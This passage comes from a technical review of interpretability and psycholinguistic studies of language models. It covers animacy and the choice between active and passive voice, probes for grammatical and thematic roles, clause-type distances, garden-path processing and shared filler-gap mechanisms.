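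Li and colleagues suggest that accessibility and competition both affect the choice, since the passive is least common where neither favours it. The evidence for accessibility is better, because speakers nearly always used the passive for a boy lifted by balloons, although the two nouns differ in animacy and should compete less. The evidence for competition is mainly the difference between 82% and 63%, which was not statistically significant. Each speaker gave only 20 responses, but Li and colleagues mention that a larger study with 35 participants replicates the findings.

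Psycholinguists also disagree about how animacy affects sentence structure. Animacy may directly lead speakers to make a noun the subject, or it may matter only in combination with thematic roles (who does what to whom). Fukumura studied this interaction in *The interplay of animacy and thematic role in structural persistence* using structural priming, the tendency to reuse the structure of the previous sentence. The same question arises for language models, because a component that seems to respond to animacy may instead respond to how likely a noun is to be the agent.

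### Which models make the same choices as people?

Li and colleagues wrote 384 short stories, 96 for each combination of head noun and agent. In one, a father holds a crying baby and a mother holds a smiling one, and the story ends with the question "Which baby is crying?" There are two possible answers:

- "The baby that is held by the father is crying."
- "The baby that the father holds is crying."

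For each model, the researchers calculated the average surprisal per token of both answers and counted the answer with the lower average as the model's choice. They then compared how often the model and the human speakers chose the passive in each condition. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation between conditions in the human data each model's choices explain.

| Model | Parameters | Overall preference | Effect of animacy | Variation explained |
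|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | passive | fewest passives for inanimate heads with animate agents, as in people | 96% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | strongly passive | not significant (p = 0.06) | 88% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | passive | fewer passives when the two nouns differ in animacy | 9% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | active | more passives for inanimate heads with animate agents than when the agent is inanimate | 44%, but in the opposite direction |

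BERT-large fits the competition account because it chooses the passive more often when both nouns are animate or both are inanimate. DistilGPT-2, the smallest model, comes closest to people's passive rates, typically differing by about 14 percentage points, compared with 55 for GPT-Neo.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues' statistics match a regression on just four data points, one average per condition. A model can also score well on this measure while hardly responding to animacy. If a model chose the passive 99.6%, 99.5%, 98.2% and 96.3% of the time in the four conditions, its rates would correlate perfectly with the human rates of 96%, 95%, 82% and 63%. This probably helps explain why BERT-base scores 88% even though it chooses the passive almost everywhere.

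Averaging surprisal over tokens may also favour the passive. The passive answer about the baby has ten words and the active one has eight. Suppose that each word is one token and, with invented numbers, that the passive has a total surprisal of 30 bits and the active 26. The passive then has the lower average (3.0 against 3.25), so the model counts as choosing it, even though the active sentence as a whole is 16 times as probable (2⁴ = 16). Li and colleagues acknowledge that totals would better reflect the probability of the whole sentence. Averaging affects all four conditions, so it casts more doubt on the models' overall preferences than on the differences between conditions.

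Another problem is that the passive answer could have lower surprisal after animate head nouns even if the model had no preference for passives. "The baby that is" could lead to a passive, but it could also continue with "holding a rattle". That would be a subject relative clause, in which the head noun is the one acting. A baby is more likely than a box to hold something, so "is" may be more predictable after an animate noun simply because a subject relative is more likely, and this would lower the surprisal of the passive answer. Wagers and Pendleton (2015) raise a related difficulty in research on human readers, where it is hard to separate the effect of predicting a relative clause from the effort of integrating its words into the sentence.

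Measuring surprisal word by word would help test whether the effect comes from expecting a subject relative. If animacy lowers the surprisal of "is" but not of "held by", it probably does. If animacy also lowers the surprisal of "held by", that expectation doesn't fully explain the effect. Li and colleagues also suggest word-level measurements for future work, but their reason is that these may be closer to how people process sentences.

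### Asking models to choose

Li and colleagues also gave the same stories to eight models and asked them which answer sounds most natural to a native speaker. They used the four models from the first test and four chat models from 2024 and early 2025.

GPT-4o-mini's choices were the closest to people's. Its passive rates explained 96% of the variation in theirs, although it chose the passive about 19 percentage points less often overall. DeepSeek-R1 hardly distinguished a man punched by a woman from a sandbag punched by a woman. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always chose the active. When it gave reasons, it described actives as more direct and natural and passives as too formal, which sounds more like style-guide advice than an account of how people describe pictures.

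DistilGPT-2 did much worse on this test. Its answers explained only 12% of the variation in the human data, compared with 96% when the researchers measured surprisal. Small models without instruction training can't reliably answer questions about language, so we can't infer much about their grammar from this result. The prompt format may also have affected the answers, because it labels the passive as option 1 and the active as option 2. If the order never changed, a model that tends to pick the first option would seem to prefer passives, which might be why both BERT models chose the passive almost every time.

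### Do models copy the pattern from their training data?

A model could match people because its training text contains the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested this on more than 8,000 sentences from OpenWebText, the collection DistilGPT-2 was trained on. They counted active and passive relative clauses in each of the four conditions. The passive rates explained only 12% of the variation in the human data and 26% in DistilGPT-2's choices. They conclude that training data alone cannot explain the model's sensitivity to animacy.

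The sample is too small to support this conclusion. Only 1.34% of the sentences contained an object relative clause, and the published percentages correspond to 107 clauses. Five of these had an animate head and an animate agent, and two had an animate head and an inanimate agent. Each group contained one passive. The animate-head half of the comparison therefore depends on seven clauses, and if one more of them had been passive, the passive rate would have risen by 20 percentage points in the first group or 50 in the second.

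Even a large sample would not settle the question, because a model can learn about animacy from other constructions. Main clauses also tend to have people as agents, and "The boy was bitten by a dog" makes an animate patient the subject, as "the boy who was bitten by a dog" does. A model that generalised from main clauses to relative clauses would be learning from statistical patterns in its training data, but counting relative clauses would not reveal this. A better test would be to train a model on text without animate-subject passives and see whether the preference still appears.

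### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

According to Punzo and colleagues, *Mechanistic interpretability of Animacy effects on structure choice in GPT-2* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2026) identifies attention heads in GPT-2 small that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive. Giving one of these heads the value it would have had with "man" instead of "sandbag" should therefore shift the model towards the passive.

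Some attention heads must carry information about animacy because of how transformers are designed. After "the sandbag that", the model predicts the next word from the position of "that". The next word could be "is", which is compatible with a passive, or "the", which begins an active clause. Information about the sandbag can reach that position only through attention heads. Information about the agent's animacy has to come from further back, in the preceding story, because neither the active nor the passive version has mentioned the agent yet.

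This is consistent with the finding that the animacy-completion circuits consist mostly of MLPs. MLPs at the noun's position could process its animacy before the heads move it, and MLPs at "that" could then turn it into a preference for one structure.

It is harder to establish what information the heads carry, because a man is not only animate but also more likely than a sandbag to be the agent, the one who acts. A head that encoded only how likely a noun is to be an agent would therefore respond to the same change of noun. Probing studies have the same difficulty.

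### How a probe for subjects can read animacy

Suppose 80% of the subjects in a training set are animate but only 30% of the objects are. A probe that labels every animate noun "subject" and every inanimate noun "object" gets 80% of the subjects and 70% of the objects right. If there are equal numbers of subjects and objects, it is 75% accurate without any information about grammar. Its accuracy drops to 50% on sentences where both nouns are animate, and to 0% on sentences like "The storm frightened the farmer", where only the object is animate.

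How serious this confusion is depends on the training sentences. Gregorio and colleagues found that animacy is linked much more closely to being the agent than to being the subject, so the confusion should be worst in a training set of active sentences about actions, where the agent is normally the subject.

The bias towards animate nouns that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in *Deep Subjecthood* may be an influence of this kind. Their classifiers' decisions also depended on whether the verb was passive. Li and colleagues cite Papadimitriou's later dissertation to support the view that models represent subjecthood as a matter of degree, with animacy central to it.

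But the bias could also come from the classifiers. A model might store grammatical role and animacy along separate directions. If the role signal is noisy and animacy helps to predict the label, the classifier will learn to use both, and will favour animate nouns even though the model keeps the two properties separate. One way to test this is to train the classifier on sentences in which animacy does not predict grammatical role. If it still favoured animate nouns, that would be much stronger evidence that the model mixes the two.

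### Sentences that separate animacy from role

Researchers can tell what a classifier responds to by crossing animacy with voice and word order. The table shows the noun "teacher" in four sentences.

| Sentence | Animate? | Grammatical subject? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | yes | yes | yes |
| The laptop was bought by the teacher. | yes | no | yes |
| The laptop bought the teacher. | yes | no | no |
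| The teacher was bought by the laptop. | yes | yes | no |

A classifier that detects animacy gives "teacher" the same label in all four sentences. One that detects grammatical role groups the first sentence with the fourth, and one that detects thematic role groups the first with the second. Most ordinary text resembles the first two sentences, so a high score on such text doesn't show whether the classifier detects agents or animacy.

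These four sentences still do not separate being the subject from coming first. Object relative clauses can, as in "the laptop that the teacher bought", where "teacher" is the subject of "bought" but comes after "laptop". The last two sentences in the table are also absurd, so a model may process them unusually. Pairs with two people, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", avoid most of this problem. Both nouns are animate, so a classifier cannot use animacy to identify the subject.

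*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) tested BERT and GPT-2 on two kinds of unusual sentences: natural ones with inanimate subjects or animate objects, and ones with the subject and object swapped. The probes' classifications depended largely on the noun itself in early layers, while word order became crucial in later ones. A probe for "subject" may therefore succeed at an early layer because it detects the kind of noun, and at a later layer because it detects the noun's role in that sentence. The accuracy curve for ordinary sentences would not reveal this change.

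Thematic roles are harder to find in a model's activations. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning and colleagues compared sentences with the same agent and patient to sentences with those roles reversed. In four language models, the similarity between two sentences' representations reflected their syntax but not whether their roles matched. People's similarity judgements did reflect the roles. They found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads captured it reliably and independently of syntax.

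The same kind of contrast could show what information the heads in GPT-2 small carry when they affect the choice between active and passive. A researcher could write one story in which a man punches a woman and another in which she punches him, then compare each head's output when the model next reads "the man that". The man is animate in both stories, so a head that carries only animacy should give about the same output. If the output changes consistently with his role across many such stories, the head carries information about who did what to whom.

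## Where do models represent clause type and clause boundaries?

Probes can detect an embedded clause's type in most layers of a language model, so no single layer stands out as the place where models represent it. Chen and Chin found this in 13 models by comparing questions such as "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", but they did not measure the models' output. A study of temporarily ambiguous sentences did measure output, and found that features marking subjects, objects and the ends of clauses affect the model's prediction of the next word. In the model it examined most closely, these features are mainly in the later layers.

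### Three questions with the same parse tree

Each of Chen and Chin's 1,000 items consists of three questions, one for each clause type, with the same embedded subject and verb. For example, "What did she see him eat?" contains a bare clause, "What did she expect him to eat?" contains an infinitival clause, and "What did she think he ate?" contains a finite clause.

For each layer, Chen and Chin trained a structural probe on ordinary parsed English. They used these probes, without further training, to measure two distances in each question, one from "what" to the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and one from that subject to the embedded verb ("eat" or "ate").

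In the parse tree that Chen and Chin assume, "what" and the embedded subject both depend directly on the embedded verb. The subject is therefore one link from the verb and two links from "what" in all three questions. A probe that recovered only these links would give the same distances for all three, so any difference should come from something the tree leaves out. In an automatic parser's output, the subject-verb distance was constant in 98.8% of items and the distance from "what" to the subject was constant in 79.4%. In the remaining items, the distances varied by one link.

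The idea of holding the dependency tree constant comes from *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025). "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have identical dependency trees, but in generative syntax "wanted" takes a larger complement than "seemed". Kennedy tested 33,120 such sentences on eight small models. The average probe distance from "they" to "annoy" was 2.04 with verbs like "wanted" and 1.82 with verbs like "seemed". From "annoy" to "him", where the theory predicts no difference, it was 1.50 with both. The theory also predicts a difference in the distance from "they" to "to", but this difference was significant in only two of the eight models.

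The two sentences also differ in meaning, because wanting is something that "they" do and seeming is not. Kennedy accepts that this difference could explain the result, but argues that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated. In preliminary work on the three question types that Chen and Chin use, Kennedy found that the distance from "what" to the embedded verb grows with the size of the complement.

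### What phase theory predicts

Chen and Chin interpret their results using phases. In Chomsky's theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages, and a phase is a part that it completes and then closes off. Later steps can reach only the edge of a completed phase, so a phrase like "what" must pass through each edge to reach the front of the question. English has two kinds of phase: the full clause, and the verb phrase together with the layer that introduces its agent. "What" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one.

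If these boundaries affect a model's activations, the distance between "what" and the embedded subject should be largest in the finite question, smaller in the infinitival one, and smallest in the bare one. A phase boundary also separates the embedded subject from the embedded verb in both the infinitival and the finite question, which should increase the distance between them. But in the finite question the two are also inside the same full clause, and Chen and Chin assume that sharing this phase reduces their distance by more than the boundary increases it.

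Phase theory is not about distances between vectors. It predicts a shorter distance in finite clauses only when combined with the assumption about which effect is larger. Chen and Chin describe this account as only one possible explanation.

### Results across layers

The models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Distances in the bare question, which is the baseline, are about 2 to 3. The other two clause types change these distances by roughly 0.1 to 0.5, or 5 to 20%.

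In all 13 models, "what" was further from the embedded subject in finite questions than in bare ones. This difference was significant in 94% of layers in the median model and 63% in the weakest, Gemma 3 1B. The increase was smaller and less consistent for infinitival questions, and in three models the typical effect was near zero or slightly negative.

The distance between the embedded subject and verb was shorter than the baseline in finite clauses and longer in infinitival ones, in every model and in most layers. The table shows the median change for five of the models and the number of layers with a significant change in that direction.

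| Model | Finite | Layers | Infinitival | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.16 | 17 of 26 | +0.15 | 18 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.18 | 52 of 62 | +0.16 | 52 of 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.14 | 26 of 32 | +0.28 | 32 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.16 | 26 of 32 | +0.31 | 26 of 32 |
| Qwen 3 14B | −0.29 | 38 of 40 | +0.08 | 22 of 40 |

With 1,000 items, even small differences can be statistically significant, and the counts show only where clause type can be read from the model, not where the model computes it. *Derivational Probing* (2025) looked more directly at the order in which BERT builds a parse. It found that small phrases emerge in lower layers and the clause structure around the main verb emerges in higher ones.

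The number of words between the subject and the verb explains part of the result. In the infinitival question, "to" separates "him" from "eat", which could make the distance longer. But neither "he ate" nor "him eat" has any words between the subject and the verb, so the number of words can't explain why the finite distance is shorter.

The main verbs also differ in meaning, since "think" is about belief and "expect" and "want" are about expectations and desires. Chen and Chin therefore repeated the test with "expect" in both questions ("What did she expect he ate?"). The subject-verb distance was still longer in the infinitival question in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. However, the finite distance was no longer below the baseline in four of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These exceptions matter because word distance cannot explain a shorter distance in finite clauses, whereas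 the extra "to" would produce a longer one in infinitival clauses.

### Swapping the main verb

Chen and Chin used activation patching to keep the words constant. They ran a model on an infinitival question and replaced the residual stream at "expect" with its value at a verb like "think" from a finite question. They also did the reverse. The patch worked best at layer 1 and had less effect the closer it was to the layers where they measured the distances. They measured these at the layer where the original difference was largest and at its two neighbours, and reported the largest significant change of the three.

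Under the phase account, inserting a finite verb should move the embedded subject away from "what" and towards the embedded verb, and inserting an infinitival verb should do the opposite. All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of 13 models. If the signs were random and independent, this pattern would appear in fewer than one model on average. The table shows one of the eight models and the five exceptions, with wrong signs in bold.

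| Model | Finite verb inserted: "what" to subject | Finite verb inserted: subject to verb | Infinitival verb inserted: "what" to subject | Infinitival verb inserted: subject to verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | + | − | − | + |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | −0.37 | −0.41 | +0.49 |
| Gemma 3 1B | **−0.28** | −0.15 | **+0.29** | +0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **−0.20** | −0.41 | **+0.20** | +0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.43 | **+0.26** | −0.43 | +0.30 |
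| Qwen 3 1.7B | +0.22 | **+0.34** | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.57 | **+0.35** | −0.62 | +0.19 |

Chen and Chin have no explanation for why these models differ. In the last three, both swaps moved the subject and verb farther apart, which may only reflect disruption. Replacing a verb's state at layer 1 is close to typing a different verb, and the result, "What did she think him to eat?", is not a normal English sentence. But disruption can't explain the results in the eight successful models, because the two swaps had opposite effects in them.

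As a control, Chen and Chin swapped verbs of the same type, such as one finite verb for another. This usually had little effect, at most 0.08 in 11 of the models. But in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the eight models counted as successes, the largest control effect (0.17) was bigger than one of the four changes that its success depends on (0.08).

The control shows that the effect depends on the type of verb, but verbs of one type also share some meaning. Using "expect" on both sides of the swap would not separate the two, because the models read from left to right. The state at "expect" is the same whether "him to eat" or "he ate" follows, so the swap would change nothing. For the same reason, the patch can't transfer the type of the embedded clause itself, only what the main verb suggests about the clause to come.

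### Explanations other than phases

The subject-verb result may come from how linguists annotated the probes' training data. Chen and Chin trained their probes on a collection of English text parsed according to Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. The scheme's official guidelines for this kind of complement, *xcomp*, treat "them" in "We expect them to change their minds" as the object of "expect", not the subject of "change". The path from "them" to "change" therefore has two links, whereas the path from "he" to "ate" in "he ate" has one. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* includes an example from another English collection in which a pronoun before a bare verb is annotated the same way.

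Counting links by these rules gives different distances from the ones that Chen and Chin assume:

| | "see him eat" | "expect him to eat" | "think he ate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to verb, as Chen and Chin assume | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject to verb, by the guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "What" to subject, as Chen and Chin assume | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "What" to subject, by the guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A probe that had learned the annotation guidelines would put the subject and verb closer together in the finite question than in the bare one. If the extra "to" also increased the distance in the infinitival question, the probe would produce the pattern that Chen and Chin observed, and phases wouldn't be needed to explain it. They mention an analysis in which "him" attaches to the main verb, but reply that their design requires only a constant distance, which they checked. Their check is inconclusive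 because it used a parser with a different annotation scheme from the training data. A good test would be to retrain the probes on text in which "him" is annotated as the subject of "eat". If the distance in the finite question were then no longer shorter, the annotation would be the likely cause of the original difference.

The annotation can't explain the distance between "what" and the embedded subject. Under the guidelines, the two should be closer in the finite question, but the probes put them further apart. Phase theory fits this result better, although the result also has a simpler description. "What" is the first word, so in a model that reads from left to right its vector is the same in all three questions, and the patch doesn't change it either. Any change in the distance must therefore come from the embedded subject's vector.

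That vector could change just because "him" becomes "he", but the patch shows that this isn't the full explanation, since the distance changes in most models even when the word stays the same. The type of main verb therefore affects how a model represents the noun after it, perhaps as the verb's object or as the subject of a new clause. This is a finding about syntax, but it does not require the model to have anything like phases. However, it does not explain why a finite verb would move the noun away from "what" in most models, which the phase account predicts.

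Researchers could test whether any of this affects what a model writes by shifting the embedded subject's vector only along the directions that the probe uses, then measuring the logits for the next word. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar with relative clauses in BERT.

### Ambiguous sentences

Someone who has read only "After the woman drank the water" doesn't yet know where the first clause ends. It may end after "water", where a comma could follow, or after "drank", with "the water" starting the main clause, as in "After the woman drank the water was all gone". Psycholinguists call sentences like the last one garden-path sentences because readers tend to choose the first structure and slow down when it turns out to be wrong.

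*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) used them to find out which parts of a model determine the next word. Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Gemma 2 2B. For 24 sentences of the "drank the water" type, they compared the probability of a comma with that of "was". Another 24 were like "The guitarist knew the song", where a full stop makes "the song" the object of "knew" and "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Both models preferred the comma in the first type but "was" in the second. Hanna and Mueller dropped a third type because neither continuation they measured was likely.

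They worked with features from sparse autoencoders rather than whole heads or MLPs. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct an activation by combining a few features from a large set (32,768 for each activation in Pythia). Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "the" or the object of a verb, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can ablate or raise one feature without changing the others. Setting a feature to zero is also less artificial than zeroing a head, because most features are already zero on most inputs.

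Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients to estimate every feature's effect on the two continuations. In Pythia, 65 features passed their threshold for the "drank the water" sentences and 155 for the "knew the song" sentences. They labelled all of these features by hand, using texts that activated them. Most were in the word vectors or the first two layers and responded to a single word. Features for sentence structure appeared mainly in the later layers. In layer 3 (counting from 0), one responds to subjects of embedded clauses. In layer 4, one responds to object nouns and nouns after prepositions, and another to words that could end a subordinate clause.

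These features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller tested the circuits by switching off all features outside them, except those in the earliest layers. They measured faithfulness, the ratio of the circuit's effect to the full model's. The Pythia circuits scored 0.20 for "knew the song" and 3.48 for "drank the water". The second score is above 1 probably because the circuit left out many features that favour the comma. The scores for Gemma were 0.07 and 0.23. According to Hanna and Mueller, getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

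### Changing the features

To test their labels, Hanna and Mueller tried to reverse which continuation the models rated as more likely. For the "drank the water" sentences in Pythia, they set the subject features to a high value at the last noun and the object features to zero. They also turned the clause-end features on at "drank" and off at "water". These changes made "was" more likely than the comma. The corresponding changes made the full stop the more likely continuation after "The guitarist knew the song", while changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results were the same on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

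Hanna and Mueller's experiment is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than Chen and Chin's patch, because it measures the model's next word. But Hanna and Mueller changed the features for subjects, objects and clause ends all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clause-end features contribute by themselves. Random features are also a weak control, since most of them have nothing to do with the sentence. A stronger control would use influential features that are unrelated to syntax.

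In Gemma, the intervention also reversed both preferences, but one reversal means little. After "The guitarist knew the song", the probability of a full stop rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell almost to zero. Hanna and Mueller suspect that other continuations had become more likely than either, so the intervention may have disrupted the prediction more than it changed how the model read the sentence.

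### Are both readings active at once?

In the ambiguous sentences, Pythia's features for both readings were active. Their average activations were between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both structures at the same time. This would help it predict the next word, since either continuation is possible.

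Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to predict whether the last noun depends on the verb. In every layer but the last, the probes gave both readings a moderate probability. This adds only limited support for the claim that the model represents both readings, because the probes usually gave some probability to the wrong reading even in sentences with only one possible structure, such as "After the politician rejected the bill". Measuring the features' activations on those sentences would show whether the features distinguish them from ambiguous sentences better than the probes do. Even if they do, a model could represent two structures without recognising that the sentence is ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller leave that question to future work.

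### Follow-up questions

People sometimes keep believing the wrong reading of a sentence after they finish it. For example, "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, but many people who read it say yes when asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?". If a model answers such questions using the structure it computed while processing the sentence, it should reuse the same features.

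Pythia couldn't do the task and often gave the same answer to every question. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about "knew the song" sentences and 70.9% of those about "drank the water" sentences. But the features most important for its answers had almost no overlap with those most important for predicting the next word (0% for the first sentence type and 0.2% for the second). Many of the answer features just promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its earlier analysis nor builds a new syntactic one.

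The overlap figures may exaggerate the difference. Hanna and Mueller scored features by their effect on "Yes" versus "No", and the correct answer is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. A feature for the correct structure should promote "Yes" for "Did the boy smile?" and "No" for "Did the boy feed the chicken?". If they averaged the scores over all questions, these effects would partly cancel, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would keep its full score.

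Ablation avoids this problem because it measures whether the answers are correct. When Hanna and Mueller removed the ten features that most favoured one reading or the other in the "knew the song" sentences, accuracy on questions about them stayed at 83.3%. For the "drank the water" sentences, accuracy either stayed the same or rose by two percentage points. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to depend much on these features for its answers, but it may use syntactic features that Hanna and Mueller did not find, since they identified so little of the circuit.

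## Do different constructions and languages use the same components?

Different constructions and languages often use some of the same components. In English questions, relative clauses and clefts, the Pythia models send information about the displaced phrase through the same few attention heads. They have no such common route for words like "any", which also depend on something earlier in the sentence. Models also reuse some of their components for agreement across languages, and they reuse more when the languages have similar grammar.

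### How researchers test for sharing

Researchers usually test for transfer by finding an intervention that works on one construction and applying it to another without further training. Suppose that changing a model's activations along one direction makes it predict a full stop instead of "him" after "I know that the man liked", as if the sentence began "I know who". If the same direction also works on clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"), the model probably represents the displaced phrase in a similar way in both constructions.

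Transfer can succeed for a trivial reason. Many of these sentences end in a full stop, so a direction that only raises the full stop's logit would work on all of them, even if it had nothing to do with displaced phrases. Researchers therefore need a control with the same possible next words but no displaced phrase. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the intervention may depend on the particular words researchers used to find it.

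A simpler approach is to patch each construction separately and compare which attention heads matter. If the same heads matter for questions and clefts, the model uses the same components for both, though those heads may carry different information in each. Conversely, a shared direction in the residual stream doesn't show that two constructions use the same heads, because different heads could write to that direction in each.

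### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole activation swaps everything in it. The vector at "liked" contains the verb's meaning, its tense and much else besides the fact that "who" came earlier. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, learns which part of the vector to swap. It works as follows:

1. Take a minimal pair. After "I know that the man liked" (the base), the next word should be something like "him". After "I know who the man liked" (the source), it should be a full stop.
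2. Run the model on both and save their vectors, b and s, from the same layer and position.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R. This describes each vector along new axes without changing any lengths or angles. A property that involved many of the original numbers may then involve only one or a few.
4. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and rotate the result back.
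5. Finish the base run from the new vector and see how probable the source's next word has become.
6. Adjust R to make that word more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Studies of syntax usually set k to 1, so only one axis matters. If a is a vector of length 1 along that axis, the swap is

new vector = b + (s·a − b·a) a

In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, let the base vector be b = (2, 1), the source vector be s = (9, 2) and the direction be a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 2 and s·a = 7, so DAS adds 5a = (3, 4) to the base vector and gets (5, 5). The new vector has the source's value along a and keeps the base's value at right angles to it. Ordinary patching would replace the whole base vector with (9, 2).

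Training looks for the a that minimises

−Σ log p(y_s | b, s)

where y_s is the source's next word and p is its probability after the swap. The sum runs over all training pairs.

To score a direction on new sentences, researchers use a log odds ratio:

score = log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_s) before the swap) × (p(y_s) / p(y_b) after the swap) ]

Here y_b is the base's next word. If "him" is 10 times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is 5 times as probable as "him" after it, the score is log(10 × 5) ≈ 3.9. The score equals the change in the logit difference between the two, so a score of 0 means the swap did not change that difference.

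### Seven filler-gap constructions

Boguraev and colleagues applied DAS to seven English constructions. The table shows a minimal pair for each. The word or punctuation mark that the model has to predict is in bold.

| Construction | With a filler and gap | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked**.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked**.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
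| Main-clause question | Who did the man like**?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked**.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked**.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

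They studied three Pythia models and report mainly on the one with 1.4 billion parameters, since the others gave similar results. For every layer and every position from the filler onwards, they trained one direction on a single construction and another on six constructions, holding out the seventh for testing. Each training set had 400 sentences.

The study used two controls. The first, subject-verb agreement ("The boy that the man liked is", "The boys that the man liked are"), links words a similar distance apart but has no gap. The second has no filler but has the same possible next words: a full stop after an intransitive verb like "ran", and "him" after "liked".

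Directions learned from six constructions worked on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, their effect was significantly larger than on either control at every position from the filler to the verb. This is good evidence that the model represents the constructions in partly the same way, and the control with "ran" and "liked" makes it unlikely that the directions merely promote a full stop. The comparison is more informative about position than about layer, because Boguraev and colleagues used the best layer's score at each position.

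Transfer was stronger when animacy matched, although animacy should not change the structure. A direction learned from sentences about people ("who") worked better on other sentences about people than on sentences about things ("what"), and vice versa. The difference was significant at all four positions. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when the new sentence shares words with the old one.

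That comparison may also be confounded by shared words, because sentences that match in animacy often have words in common. "Who" becomes "what" when the filler changes from a person to a thing, so the model may be responding to the question word rather than to animacy. Topicalization and clefts can separate the two because their fillers can be different words with the same animacy, such as "the boy" and "the teacher." If a direction learned from one set of person nouns worked better on other person nouns than on nouns for things, animacy would be the more likely cause.

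Transfer between two constructions was stronger when they had the same type of filler or sat inside the same type of phrase. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer than common ones, while common ones tended to transfer slightly more to others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model learns robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for rare ones. But relative clauses, the most frequent of the seven constructions, transferred little to the others, and topicalization, one of the rare ones, received little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to a lack of grammatical similarity to the other constructions. This is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity.

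### Filler-gap dependencies across two clauses

A filler can also cross a clause boundary, as in "I know who the woman said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues took directions learned from one-clause sentences and tested them on sentences like this. The directions worked at "who", "the" and "woman", as expected, since the model cannot yet know that a second clause is coming. Their effect dropped at "said", rose again over the following words and was clearly above chance at "liked".

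Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms in main and embedded clauses. The recovery at "liked" allows a milder interpretation, in which the direction at the verb of a one-clause sentence represents that the gap comes next. The direction would be useless at "said", where the model has to keep the filler for later, and useful again at "liked". Whether the verb is next to the gap would then matter more than the type of clause.

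### Three attention heads in Pythia 1B

Finding a direction in the residual stream does not show which components wrote it there, so Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched individual heads and MLPs on the same seven constructions. They also compared eight contexts that allow "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items. These words need a context such as a negation or a question. For example, "No patient has liked any" can begin a grammatical sentence, but "The patient has liked any" normally can't.

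Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer and head, both counted from 0) stood out among Pythia 1B's 128 attention heads in all the filler-gap constructions. The results suggest that MLPs process the filler in the early layers, attention heads copy the information to the verb in the middle layers, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. Punzo and colleagues proposed a very similar route for animacy. Consistent with this route, patching the residual stream at the verb had a much larger effect from about layer 7 onwards. The same heads were important in 20 sentences from real text, and the constructions also shared heads in the other Pythia and Gemma models.

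A control task about capitals ("Paris is the capital of France") gave a different pattern, so these heads don't carry every kind of information from an earlier word to a later one.

Kumon and Yanaka found no common pattern across the contexts that allow "any" and "ever". After "No", the information reached the end of the prompt in earlier layers than in other contexts. In conditionals ("if the guest eats any") and superlatives ("the fastest kid that had liked any"), different attention and MLP blocks had the largest effects. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the patterns vary because the contexts differ in meaning as well as structure.

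They also followed the filler-gap heads through training. Questions after "know" are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in a collection of English text. After 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps, patching the residual stream had nearly its final effect on these questions. For pseudo-clefts, the effect was still below its final level after 10,000 steps. Both constructions eventually relied on the same heads. These results fit the idea that models develop a mechanism for frequent constructions first.

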